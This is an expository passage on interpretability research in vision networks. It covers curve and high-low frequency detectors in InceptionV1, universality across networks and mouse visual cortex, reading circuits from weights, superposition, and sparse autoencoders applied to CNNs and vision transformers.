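A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one property of the image, such as orientation. The team took photographs that excite curve detectors, rotated each one in small steps, and recorded every detector in the family at each step. Each detector's response peaked at its preferred orientation and fell smoothly on both sides. As one detector stopped responding, the next became active. This pattern is good evidence that the units detect the same feature at different orientations. If a unit detected clocks instead, there would be no reason to expect another unit to take its place as the photograph rotated.

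Photographs don't come with measurements of curvature, so the team also drew curves and varied their orientation and radius separately. Some of these simple drawings raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and filling in the shape made little difference. More tightly curved lines excited a detector over a wider range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues explain that a tighter curve itself contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them.

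The detectors also responded partly to straight edges, so they might have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. The team tested this with drawings of angles. A detector responded weakly when either arm of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The strongest response rose each time the team rounded the corner further. The weak response to edges and angles is therefore consistent with curve detection, and no separate function is needed to explain it.

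In drawn images, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The detectors are much less robust than the smooth response curves from rotated photographs suggest.

The claim that the family covers every orientation also needed correction. The tuning curves for mixed3b had two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues thought units with two preferred orientations helped to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeats the drawn-curve test on learned directions in the network and finds more curve detectors in the gaps between the original units. The original survey missed them because it covered only single units.

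Controlled images can mislead when the researcher varies the wrong property. Unit 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looks like a detector for upward curves when tested on flat drawn curves, but it also has unexplained responses at two other orientations. Its dataset examples show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, which led Cammarata and colleagues to describe it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

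### Whether other networks learn the same features

If similar units appear in networks that different people trained in different ways, they are less likely to be accidents of one network. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and one other family of early units in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, and offered this as anecdotal evidence for universality. They also warned against relying on correlated activations to match units, because detectors for different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies, would often activate together.

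*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) automates the search for shared units. An image generator produces a set of images, and several other networks process them. Two units match if each is among the other's nearest neighbours when units are compared by where in the images they activate. A unit in the generator counts as a Rosetta neuron if it has a match in every other network.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version, in which two units match only if each is the other's closest match. They compared image generators with three families of vision transformers, using 50,000 generated images and networks with roughly 40,000 to 600,000 units. The number of matches grew as the number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with 15 times as many units has about five times as many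 matches, so the share of units with a match is about a third as large. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend, which shows that the matching procedure alone does not create the trend.

Dravid and colleagues suggest that a unit devoted mainly to one important feature is likely to recur across networks, while units that mix several features do so differently in each network. Consistent with this, matched units became more selective as networks grew, and other units remained less selective. The result supports universality for some units but counts against it for whole networks. The problem of the fur detector also remains, because the closest match in another network may not detect the same feature.

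In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision networks without matching their units. For each network, they measured how similarly the second-to-last layer represented each pair of 22,248 object photographs. They then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension lists how strongly every photograph belongs to it. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its counterparts in the other networks, corrected so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

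Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network agreed only up to about 0.84, so the highest score is better than it first appears. Raters who looked at the 64 strongest photographs for each dimension found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. The universal dimensions mostly concerned kinds of object, such as animals or food. This fits the idea that networks converge on features that people can understand, though the raters saw only the strongest examples.

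However, the dimensions specific to one network contributed as much to its table of similarities as the universal ones. A catalogue of shared features would therefore omit much of what each network represents. Mahner and colleagues could not explain universality by architecture, training data, training objective, size or accuracy. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted people's similarity judgements and cell activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

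The training task can determine whether a particular kind of detector appears. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, presumably because its input contained no colour.

### High-low frequency detectors in networks and mice

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested units in an image-classifying network the way physiologists test cells. Many units preferred a particular curvature in a shape's boundary wherever the shape appeared, much like cells in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. But neuroscientists already knew about curvature tuning in V4. Olah and colleagues pointed out that evidence for universality would be much stronger if researchers first discovered a feature in a network and later found it in an animal. Some neuroscientists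 had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a case.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the Circuits thread, describes fifteen such detectors in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1. They respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth or blurred content on the other. Typical dataset examples show a sharp object in front of an out-of-focus background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The units also respond to the text of a watermark, where the level of detail changes but there is no boundary between objects.

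The researchers confirmed this interpretation with drawn patterns that had fine waves on one side and broad waves on the other. They varied the pattern's orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. Similar families of units appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. The later layers of InceptionV1 use these units mainly to detect object boundaries.

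In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of cells while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained a network to predict each cell's responses. They used the network to produce 20 images per cell that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of its maximum. The next day they showed the mice these images and recorded the same cells. Averaged over the 20 images, the cells' measured response was 75% of their response to their single best image.

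For many cells, the images had two parts. One had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues tested this structure in living cells with new images that combined the fixed part with random pieces of the texture. These images produced 86% of the response to the originals. When the texture filled the whole image, the response fell to 31%.

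The link with high-low frequency detectors depends on how fine the detail is in each part. In 76.5% of cells, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues tested whether cells prefer boundaries between fine and coarse patterns by taking photographs of birds and replacing the bird and the background with striped patterns. For 99.1% of cells, the model predicted the strongest response to an image that contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of cells, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. The team did not show the striped images to the mice. In natural photographs, the predicted response was only weakly related to the amount of fine detail in either part, with median correlations of 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

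Ding and colleagues say that the mouse cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors and may find boundaries in the same way. The comparison is reasonable, and the method supports it somewhat, since the team searched for images without first choosing a feature known from networks. But the match is partial, because the mouse cells need a specific pattern on one side, whereas the network units respond to high and low frequencies in general. Most of the sampled cells also tend to prefer finer detail in one part, while the network has a small family of specialised units. Ding and colleagues did not compare individual cells with individual units. A direct test would show both the drawn patterns from the 2021 study, and check whether the cells also prefer a limited range of orientations and keep responding when the particular patterns on each side change.

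## Reading computations from the weights

Once researchers know what two units detect, they can use the weights between them to work out how the network computes one from the other.

Suppose a unit takes its input from one unit in the previous layer through a three-by-three grid of weights, with +2 on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and −1 everywhere else. These weights are hard to interpret without knowing what the earlier unit detects. Say it detects bright dots, and outputs 1 where there is a dot and 0 elsewhere. A line of three dots along the diagonal then gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal line through the middle gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. A patch filled with dots also gives 0, because the six negative weights cancel the three positive ones. The later unit therefore detects diagonal lines, and the negative weights prevent it from responding to every bright surface.

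If the earlier unit detected fur, the same weights would make the later unit respond to diagonal strips of fur. An interpretation of a weight can therefore be no better than the interpretations of the two units it connects.

A unit in a real network has a grid of weights like this for every unit in the previous layer. It multiplies the earlier units' activations by these weights and adds up the results. An earlier unit excites the later one where the weights between them are positive and inhibits it where they are negative. For a given image, multiplying each earlier activation by its weight shows how much that activation contributed to the sum. Cammarata and colleagues used this calculation to find the faint curves that had activated unit 379 in photographs that seemed to contain none.

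### How InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors

InceptionV1 has curve units in four successive layers, and the ten in mixed3b are in the third. Cammarata and colleagues describe two kinds in conv2d2, the layer just before the nine blocks. One responds most strongly to several small curves nested inside one another, and the other to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. The curve detectors in mixed3a resemble those in mixed3b, except that they also respond weakly to a curve rotated 180 degrees. Cammarata and colleagues call this weak response an echo, and the detectors in mixed3b don't have it.

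*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, explains how the network builds curve detectors in layer mixed3b from units in mixed3a. Each curve detector in mixed3b responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and takes most of its input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. A simpler curve detector with the same orientation connects to it through a five-by-five grid of weights, in which the strong positive weights form a curve. A long arc consists of short arcs, so the later unit adds up the evidence for short arcs at the places where a long one would pass. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve that the earlier detector fits better.

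Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, which could explain why the echoes disappear. Suppose a mixed3a detector for upward curves outputs 10 for an upward curve and 2 for a downward one, and its opposite does the reverse. If a mixed3b unit adds the first output and subtracts the second, an upward curve produces 10 − 2 = 8. A downward curve produces 2 − 10 = −8, which the ReLU turns into zero.

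The weights also rotate with the detector's orientation. If one curve detector is turned 90 degrees from another, its grid shows roughly the same pattern turned by 90 degrees. Convolution makes a unit use the same weights at every position, but nothing in InceptionV1's design makes one curve detector's weights a rotated copy of another's. It would be hard to explain why training produced this regularity if these units detected something other than curves.

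The outgoing weights also fit the label. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed mainly into units that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, all of which involve curves.

The weights have been less help in explaining an oddity in the optimised images. Images made for curve detectors include short lines at right angles to the curve, on both sides, and similar lines appear in many other networks. Cammarata and colleagues call this combing. The images show that the lines excite the units, but not why. One suggestion is that many curves in modern photographs really have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Another comes from the weights, which show that perpendicular lines inhibit edge detectors in an early layer. Combing might therefore be a side effect of how the network builds lines and curves, with no use of its own. Cammarata and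 colleagues did not favour any of the explanations.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The most elaborate circuit in *Zoom In* spans four layers, compared with two for the curve circuit, and detects the heads of dogs, which InceptionV1 was trained to distinguish by about a hundred breeds. Olah and colleagues found that for three layers the network has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right. These two pathways mirror each other and are mutually inhibitory at each step. In the last layer, both excite units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

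The network could have done this more crudely by adding up eyes, snout and fur wherever they occur. To see the difference, let *l* be the evidence for a left-facing head and *r* the evidence for a right-facing one. If the pathways fully inhibit each other, the left one outputs max(0, *l* − *r*), the right one outputs max(0, *r* − *l*), and the final unit adds the two.

| Image | *l* | *r* | Crude sum | With inhibition |
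|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Head facing right | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Jumble of dog parts | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The crude unit responds most strongly to the jumble, while the unit with inhibition responds only to a head facing a definite direction. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The real inhibition is less tidy than in the table, and they note that information about eyes, fur and snouts also reaches the final units by more direct routes.

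The positions of the weights agree with this account. Some units detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only when it is on the correct side. In the final step, the regions where left-facing and right-facing heads excite the unit extend from the centre in opposite directions. Olah and colleagues interpret this as letting the snouts meet at the same point.

There is less evidence for the dog-head circuit than for curves. Olah and colleagues planned a fuller article to test their account by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles Distill lists in the Circuits thread is devoted to dog heads. *Zoom In* offers a plausible reading of the main connections, but its labels for deep units are much harder to check with drawn images.

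A car detector in mixed4c has a simpler circuit. Wheels excite it at the bottom of its convolutional window, and car windows excite it at the top. The next layer has no unit that detects only cars, because the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs.

### Symmetries in the weights

The rotated curve detectors are an example of what *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls equivariance. A group of units is equivariant if changing the image in a certain way has the same effect as reordering the units. For example, if ten curve detectors are spaced 36 degrees apart and have activations of 0, 3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, rotating the image by 36 degrees moves every number one place along the list, to 0, 0, 3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Real families only approximate this, because their members are unevenly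 spaced and some families lack a member.

Rotated copies are common in the early layers of InceptionV1. Circle detectors recur at many sizes, small in early layers and large in later ones, and colour detectors recur in different hues. Rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs take their place, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts. Olah and colleagues also count looser pairings, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of a dog head.

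The weights show how the network creates these families and later removes the distinctions between their members. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth content on the other. They take their input from two groups of units in the previous layer, one that responds to high frequencies and one that responds to low frequencies, whatever their orientation. A detector has positive weights for the high-frequency group on one side of its window and for the low-frequency group on the opposite side. Rotating this pattern of weights gives the next member of the family.

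The reverse happens when the network combines units that detect green on one side and purple on the other, at different angles. The resulting unit detects a green centre surrounded by purple and has no preferred angle. The grids of weights have the same form as those for the high-low frequency detectors, with inputs and outputs swapped.

Some circuits connect one family to another. Units that detect a change of colour from top to bottom excite a detector for horizontal lines, and units that detect a change from left to right inhibit it, regardless of hue. The line detector therefore responds more strongly when the line separates two colours. The same relationship holds at other angles.

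Symmetry makes the analysis more manageable because one circuit explains a whole family. Olah and colleagues say they chose four curve detectors 90 degrees apart for their clean weights and even spacing, and the colour units for their straightforward circuit. Examples chosen for clarity can show that the symmetry exists, but not how much of the network follows it.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but its rotated units learned to detect curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and parted fur, much like units in InceptionV1. They regard this as a successful prediction. The kinds of feature the network learned are more informative than the rotated copies, which the design guaranteed.

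More recent work questions whether the individual members of a family are the right parts to put in a circuit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) analyses the curve detectors of InceptionV1 with a method that learns blocks of several directions instead of single ones. Each original unit covers a narrow range of orientations, but one block covers them all. On this view, the network represents orientation as a continuous quantity, which the ten units sample at ten points. The block also contains patterns that repeat more than once in a full turn, including one that repeats every 180 degrees, as cos(2θ) does. *Structuring Sparsity* links this pattern to the 2020 article's observation that some families repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. If the network does represent orientation continuously, the ten curve circuits are better described as one circuit that acts on an angle, though the weights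 between the original units stay the same.

Circuits might also recur from one network to another. Olah and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* that establishing this would require finding the same features over several layers of several networks, and then the same weight structure between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a suggestive case. In a vision transformer, line detectors combine into a curve detector in one layer, and curve and line detectors combine in the next into a detector for the upper half of a more complex curve. This sequence matches the one in InceptionV1, even though a transformer uses attention to move information between image patches. The networks match in the order in which features build on one another, which is weaker evidence than a match between the weights themselves. The match also concerns a feature researchers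 already knew to look for. The same transformer has circuits that combine detectors for precise positions in the image into detectors for broader regions.

### A curve detector with handwritten weights

The seventh argument for the curve label in *Zoom In* was that the team could rebuild the detectors by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) published the result in *Curve Circuits*, a network that detects curves without any training. They took the main ideas of the algorithm from InceptionV1 and chose the weights to implement them.

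Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, described the design in the Alignment Newsletter. One member of the team set the weights without looking at the original network, and the finished version had around 50,000 parameters. This version starts with Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges at one orientation. These combine into rough line detectors, then into proper lines and early curves, and finally into full curve detectors. At each stage, a unit has positive weights for simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of the shape it detects, which is the direction the shape runs at each point. Each stage consists of rotated copies of roughly one unit. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000 parameters.

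The team then drew curves with a range of radii and orientations and recorded the responses of both sets of detectors. According to *Curve Circuits*, the artificial units approximate the natural ones across the whole range. Shah points out that they don't handle varied colours and textures as well as the natural ones do. The theory behind the handwritten weights therefore covers the geometry of curve detection better than the mechanisms that make it work on real photographs, such as the circuit from colour contrast to lines.

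An optimised image would be a much weaker test of the theory. If someone rebuilt the toy corner detector without the subtraction, its optimised image would look the same, but testing it on a plain edge would reveal the mistake. Writing the weights also forces a researcher to specify which lines a curve detector combines, at which positions and with what strength. If the team had left out the inhibition between opposite orientations, the artificial units might well have responded to curves facing the wrong way.

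Matching InceptionV1's responses with hand-set weights shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves. It doesn't prove that InceptionV1 works the same way, since different weights can produce the same responses. The evidence that it does comes from InceptionV1's own weights, which the team had studied before writing theirs. The person who set the new weights didn't have the originals in view, but already knew about the circuit.

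A match on drawn curves also doesn't show that the artificial units could replace the originals in the network. To find out, a researcher would swap them in for InceptionV1's ten curve detectors and measure how well the network still classifies photographs. This test is more demanding, because later layers may rely on any property of the original units, including their responses to colour and texture and the weak responses that nobody has explained. Given the artificial units' known weakness with colour, some loss of accuracy is likely. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of research problems, includes the questions of how much performance handwritten curve detectors can recover and whether they can include colour.

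### What a circuit diagram omits

A circuit diagram shows a handful of large weights, but a curve detector in mixed3b has 6,400 weights, because it has a five-by-five grid of them for each of the 256 units in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that there are many smaller connections and that they don't understand many of them. They saw no sign in the weights of a second cause for the curve detectors' activation, but this covers only the weights they could interpret.

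Whether the small weights matter depends on how their contributions combine. Suppose that 20 large weights of 0.5 are each multiplied by an activation of 4, contributing 40 to the sum. Another 6,000 weights of size 0.01 are each multiplied by an activation of 1. If the signs of these small weights vary at random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically less than 1 in size. If they all have the same sign, they contribute 60, more than the large weights do. Together, small weights could therefore detect a widespread property of the image, such as a texture, that a diagram of the strongest connections would not show.

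Some evidence suggests that the omitted connections lead to meaningful features. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some units that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to interpretable features. A connection to an unlabelled unit may therefore be part of a circuit. A commenter in an online discussion of *Zoom In* posed the general problem as a thought experiment in which researchers who understand 95% of a network rebuild only that part and see how much performance they lose. A large loss would count against the claim that they had understood the network.

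Some weights in the diagrams are also calculated from the network's weights rather than copied directly. Many curve detectors and other units in InceptionV1 belong to branches with two steps. The first step mixes all the units of the previous layer at each position into a smaller number of intermediate units and applies a ReLU. The second step applies the three-by-three or five-by-five grids. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get a direct connection between named units, and they acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU between the steps.

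Leaving out the non-linear step can change the answer. Suppose one intermediate unit computes max(0, A − B), another passes on C, and the later unit adds the two. Multiplying the weights through gives +1 for A, −1 for B and +1 for C. With A = 0, B = 5 and C = 4, these weights give a sum of −1, so the later unit should be inactive. In the real network, the first intermediate unit outputs 0 and the sum is 4. The diagram would show B as a general inhibitor of the later unit, but B can only cancel A. Erhan and colleagues raised the same objection in 2009 to visualisations that skip the non-linear step. It also applies to the method of multiplying activations by weights for unit 379. Cammarata and colleagues treat the sum in mixed3b as a linear function of mixed3a. If the curve detectors lie behind a non-linear step, this is only approximately true.

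Researchers also have to decide which units and weights belong in the diagram. *Zoom In* offers no rule for how large a weight must be, or how much of a unit's activation the selected weights should account for. Other circuits researchers had the same difficulty. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for testing such explanations, says that researchers had generally relied on ad hoc methods and their own judgement. Automated selection can replace some of that judgement, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used it to extract the circuit behind a concentric-circle detector.

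Reading weights in detail is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Even at one month for every ten units, a single researcher would need more than 80 years to study the roughly 10,000 units of InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues reply that their investigation was unusually deep and that a family's main function is often clear at a glance. But a glance means looking at the optimised image and the dataset examples, without the detailed reading of weights that made the curve circuit convincing.

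### Where the labels come from

Circuits researchers usually name units with pictures. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah describes how *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the Circuits thread, uses a unit's optimised image as its name. He compares this to giving a variable in a program an informative name. The comparison also suggests a danger, since a person who reads a program with misleading variable names will misunderstand what it does, even though it still runs correctly.

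In the circuit diagram, the car detector responds to windows above wheels. The diagram would look just as convincing if the units labelled as wheel detectors responded to any dark circle, but a researcher relying on it would wrongly expect the car detector to ignore a row of dark plates below a window. A circuit with more labels is more likely to contain a wrong one. If each of twelve labels had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twelve were right would be only about 54%.

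*Zoom In* replies that a unit's implementation and use provide separate checks on its label. A mislabelled unit should receive inputs, or feed later units, that make no sense given its label. This is true to some extent, and it makes the assumption of independence in the last calculation too pessimistic, since an error in one label can show up as a puzzling weight elsewhere. But the labels on neighbouring units also come from optimised images and dataset examples. If those methods mislead consistently, for example by making texture detectors look like object detectors, a set of wrong labels could fit together.

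The check gives more protection when its predictions are more precise. The prediction that wheels should excite a car detector is loose, because dark circles would satisfy it nearly as well. The curve hypothesis predicts where in a five-by-five grid the positive weights should lie, which orientations should inhibit the detector, and how the pattern should rotate from one detector to the next, so few wrong labels would satisfy all three predictions.

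Curve detectors also have the advantage of being close to the pixels. Researchers can read the first layer's weights without naming any units. From there, Cammarata and colleagues could follow every chain of units up to mixed3b, and the handwritten network covers the same path without any borrowed labels. No one has done this for the dog-head detectors. Their circuit begins with units for eyes, snouts and fur that are already deep in the network, and the names of those units depend on the older programme's pictures and examples.

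## Splitting mixed units into separate features

A weight is easiest to interpret when the units at both ends have one meaning each, but many units in InceptionV1 have several. One unit, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Its optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues don't think it is responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

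No single picture can describe such a polysemantic unit. If two of these units have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers all 25 pairings, and the weight alone doesn't show which pairings matter. For example, training might have made the weight positive because cat faces help the later unit detect cats. The same weight then also passes on car fronts, and a third unit may have to cancel the effect.

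In the car circuit, a clean car detector comes one layer before the dog units that share the car feature, so the network doesn't mix cars with dogs because it fails to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues call this mixing superposition, and believe that it saves units for more important tasks. A layer with *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store many more features than it has units, with a little interference between them.

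### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 sums the evidence for a car and for a dog facing left, and unit 2 sums the evidence for a car and for a dog facing right. A later unit detects cars by computing max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1).

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Car detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
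| Two dogs, one facing each way | 1 | 1 | 1 (false) |
| Car and a dog facing left | 2 | 1 | 2 (too high) |

The network can recover the dogs too. A unit that computes max(0, unit 1 − unit 2) gives 1 for a dog facing left and 0 for a car or a dog facing right. Two units therefore represent three features, and later units decode them correctly as long as only one appears at a time. Olah and colleagues similarly say that InceptionV1 can retrieve the dog feature accurately if cars and dogs don't appear together.

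An optimised image for unit 1 might show a dog's head, a car or a mixture of the two, but it would not show that the network detects cars by combining both units. A researcher has to look at directions in activation space to see that.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy layer, a dog facing left corresponds to the direction (1, 0), a dog facing right to (0, 1) and a car to (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find such directions from a layer's activations, without any labels. Its encoder takes the list of activations *x* and computes a coefficient for each direction in a learned list, called the dictionary:

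*z*ₖ = max(0, *w*ₖ · *x* + *c*ₖ)

Here *w*ₖ is a list of weights, *c*ₖ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the dictionary's directions *d*ₖ, each multiplied by its coefficient:

rebuilt *x* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant list. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

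(squared difference between *x* and rebuilt *x*) + λ × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises large coefficients, so most of them end up at zero for any one image. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value gives fewer active directions. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the layer has units.

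The activations for a car, (1, 1), show why this can separate mixed features. If every direction has a length of 1, a dictionary with only the two dog directions needs a coefficient of 1 for each, giving a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also contains the car direction, (0.71, 0.71), a single coefficient of 1.41 reproduces the activations with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a separate direction for cars if they are common enough. But an image of two dogs facing opposite ways also gives (1, 1), so the autoencoder would encode it as a car. No method that uses only this layer could distinguish the two images, since their activations are identical.

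A learned feature therefore consists of an encoder part, which determines when the feature is active, and a direction, which determines what the feature adds to the layer.

### Returning to InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton applied this method to the network on which the circuits programme began. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, up to mixed3b, with two to eight times as many directions as units. Training used 5 billion activation samples and gave extra weight to positions with strong activations, because most positions show little besides background.

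Besides the curve detectors that fill gaps between the original units, Gorton found directions that split mixed units into separate features. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to object boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur. Unit 359 responds to curves at two very different orientations. Its three main directions were a detector for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third direction was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. The third direction's maximum activation fell, while those of the single-curve detectors rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

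Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples without measuring how common they are. For mixed3a and mixed3b, the autoencoders also covered only one of each layer's parallel branches. When Gorton later trained autoencoders on all of mixed3b, many features were spread over several branches, so the original autoencoders must have missed some. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the branch Gorton had originally studied.

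Bozoukov (2025) continued into the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. These autoencoders had 16 directions per unit and kept 32 active at a time. To connect features in neighbouring layers, Bozoukov removed a feature, found the position in the next layer where the activations changed most, and looked for the learned direction closest to those activations. In one resulting circuit, features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed a single animal feature in mixed4c, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

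This resembles the dog-head circuit of 2020, but the labels are less certain. Bozoukov describes the animal feature in one place as a detector for animals' faces and in another as a detector for animals near the bottom of the image. The study covers the layer where the network spreads its car feature across dog units, but the features it describes are mostly animals, so it doesn't show whether an autoencoder can recover the car feature.

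### Naming the learned features

An autoencoder returns unlabelled directions, which researchers label using the same methods they used for units. Gorton used optimised images and dataset examples from ten bands of activation. Bozoukov used the same combination and found that optimised images for the middle layers were often too abstract to interpret without photographs. Zhou and colleagues developed their diffusion sampler to visualise learned features, and their objections to dataset examples and optimised images apply to these features as much as to units. People find learned features easier to interpret than raw units, but each label still depends on which images someone chose to look at.

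DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, is a good example of how those images can mislead. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder to build a dictionary of 32,000 directions from about 1.4 million ImageNet images. DINOv2 represents each image patch as a list of 768 numbers, and the autoencoder rebuilt each list from eight of these directions. To find which directions matter for a task, they multiplied each direction's average activation by its effect on the output of a simple classifier trained on top of DINOv2.

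For many ImageNet classes, the most important features included one that was active almost everywhere except on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit, the feature is active on the grass but not on the rabbit. When Fel and colleagues masked the rabbit, the feature disappeared from the grass too. They call such features "Elsewhere" concepts, since their activation means roughly that the object is in the picture but not in this patch. A patch in a transformer can carry information about the entire image, so the patch that activates a feature need not contain its cause. A researcher who looked only at the highlighted patches, without changing the image and measuring the response, would mistake the feature for a background detector and might conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

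Other features in the dictionary fit earlier findings better. The features most important for separating objects from their surroundings responded along the objects' outlines. One group that helped estimate depth responded to sudden changes in fine detail, much like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

### Circuits made of learned features

If each learned feature has a single meaning, researchers should be able to use these features to read circuits that polysemantic units made unreadable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is the most thorough attempt to do this in vision. The team trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of DINOv2, CLIP and an image classifier. The residual stream is the running total that each layer of a transformer adds to. They kept autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations, and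 labelled about 6,600 features by hand.

The replacement model describes each layer as a set of these features and links the features of neighbouring layers. For one image, the importance of a link from feature *u* to a later feature *d* is

(change in the class score per unit of *d*) × (change in *d* per unit of *u*) × (*u* − its median)

If *u* is 3 above its median, each unit of *u* raises *d* by 0.5, and each unit of *d* raises the score by 2, the link from *u* to *d* has an importance of 3. The program starts with the most important features in the last layer, selects the features in the previous layer with the strongest links to them, and repeats this back to the first layer. It averages each feature over all the patches of the image, which makes the circuit small enough to read.

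In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the first six layers contribute mainly features for the colour green. Features for round shapes follow, then one for round fruit. Three layers from the end, a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears and persists through the final layer.

The team tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images by keeping the selected features and setting the others to their medians. On their measure of faithfulness, 0% means the class score with no features kept and 100% the score of the full model. If those scores were 2 and 12, a circuit that gave 10 would be 80% faithful. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the results were:

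| Circuit | Classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random learned features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

Learned features clearly allow smaller circuits. Part of the advantage probably comes from sparsity, because most features are inactive on any given image and leaving them out changes little. High faithfulness also doesn't prove that the links between features are right. The team tested the links by removing features in one layer of a circuit and measuring how far the activations of later features fell. The circuits scored about 54%, but random circuits scored 31% to 36%, so the evidence for the links is weaker than the evidence for the selected features.

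A practical test gave better support for one of the labels. The classifier partly recognised freight cars by the graffiti on them, and the circuit contained a graffiti feature. The team removed the misleading feature for each of seven such classes, then compared images of the real object with images that showed only the misleading detail. The chance that the real object received the higher score rose from 85% to 90%, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Removing those features should not have helped if the labels had been badly wrong.

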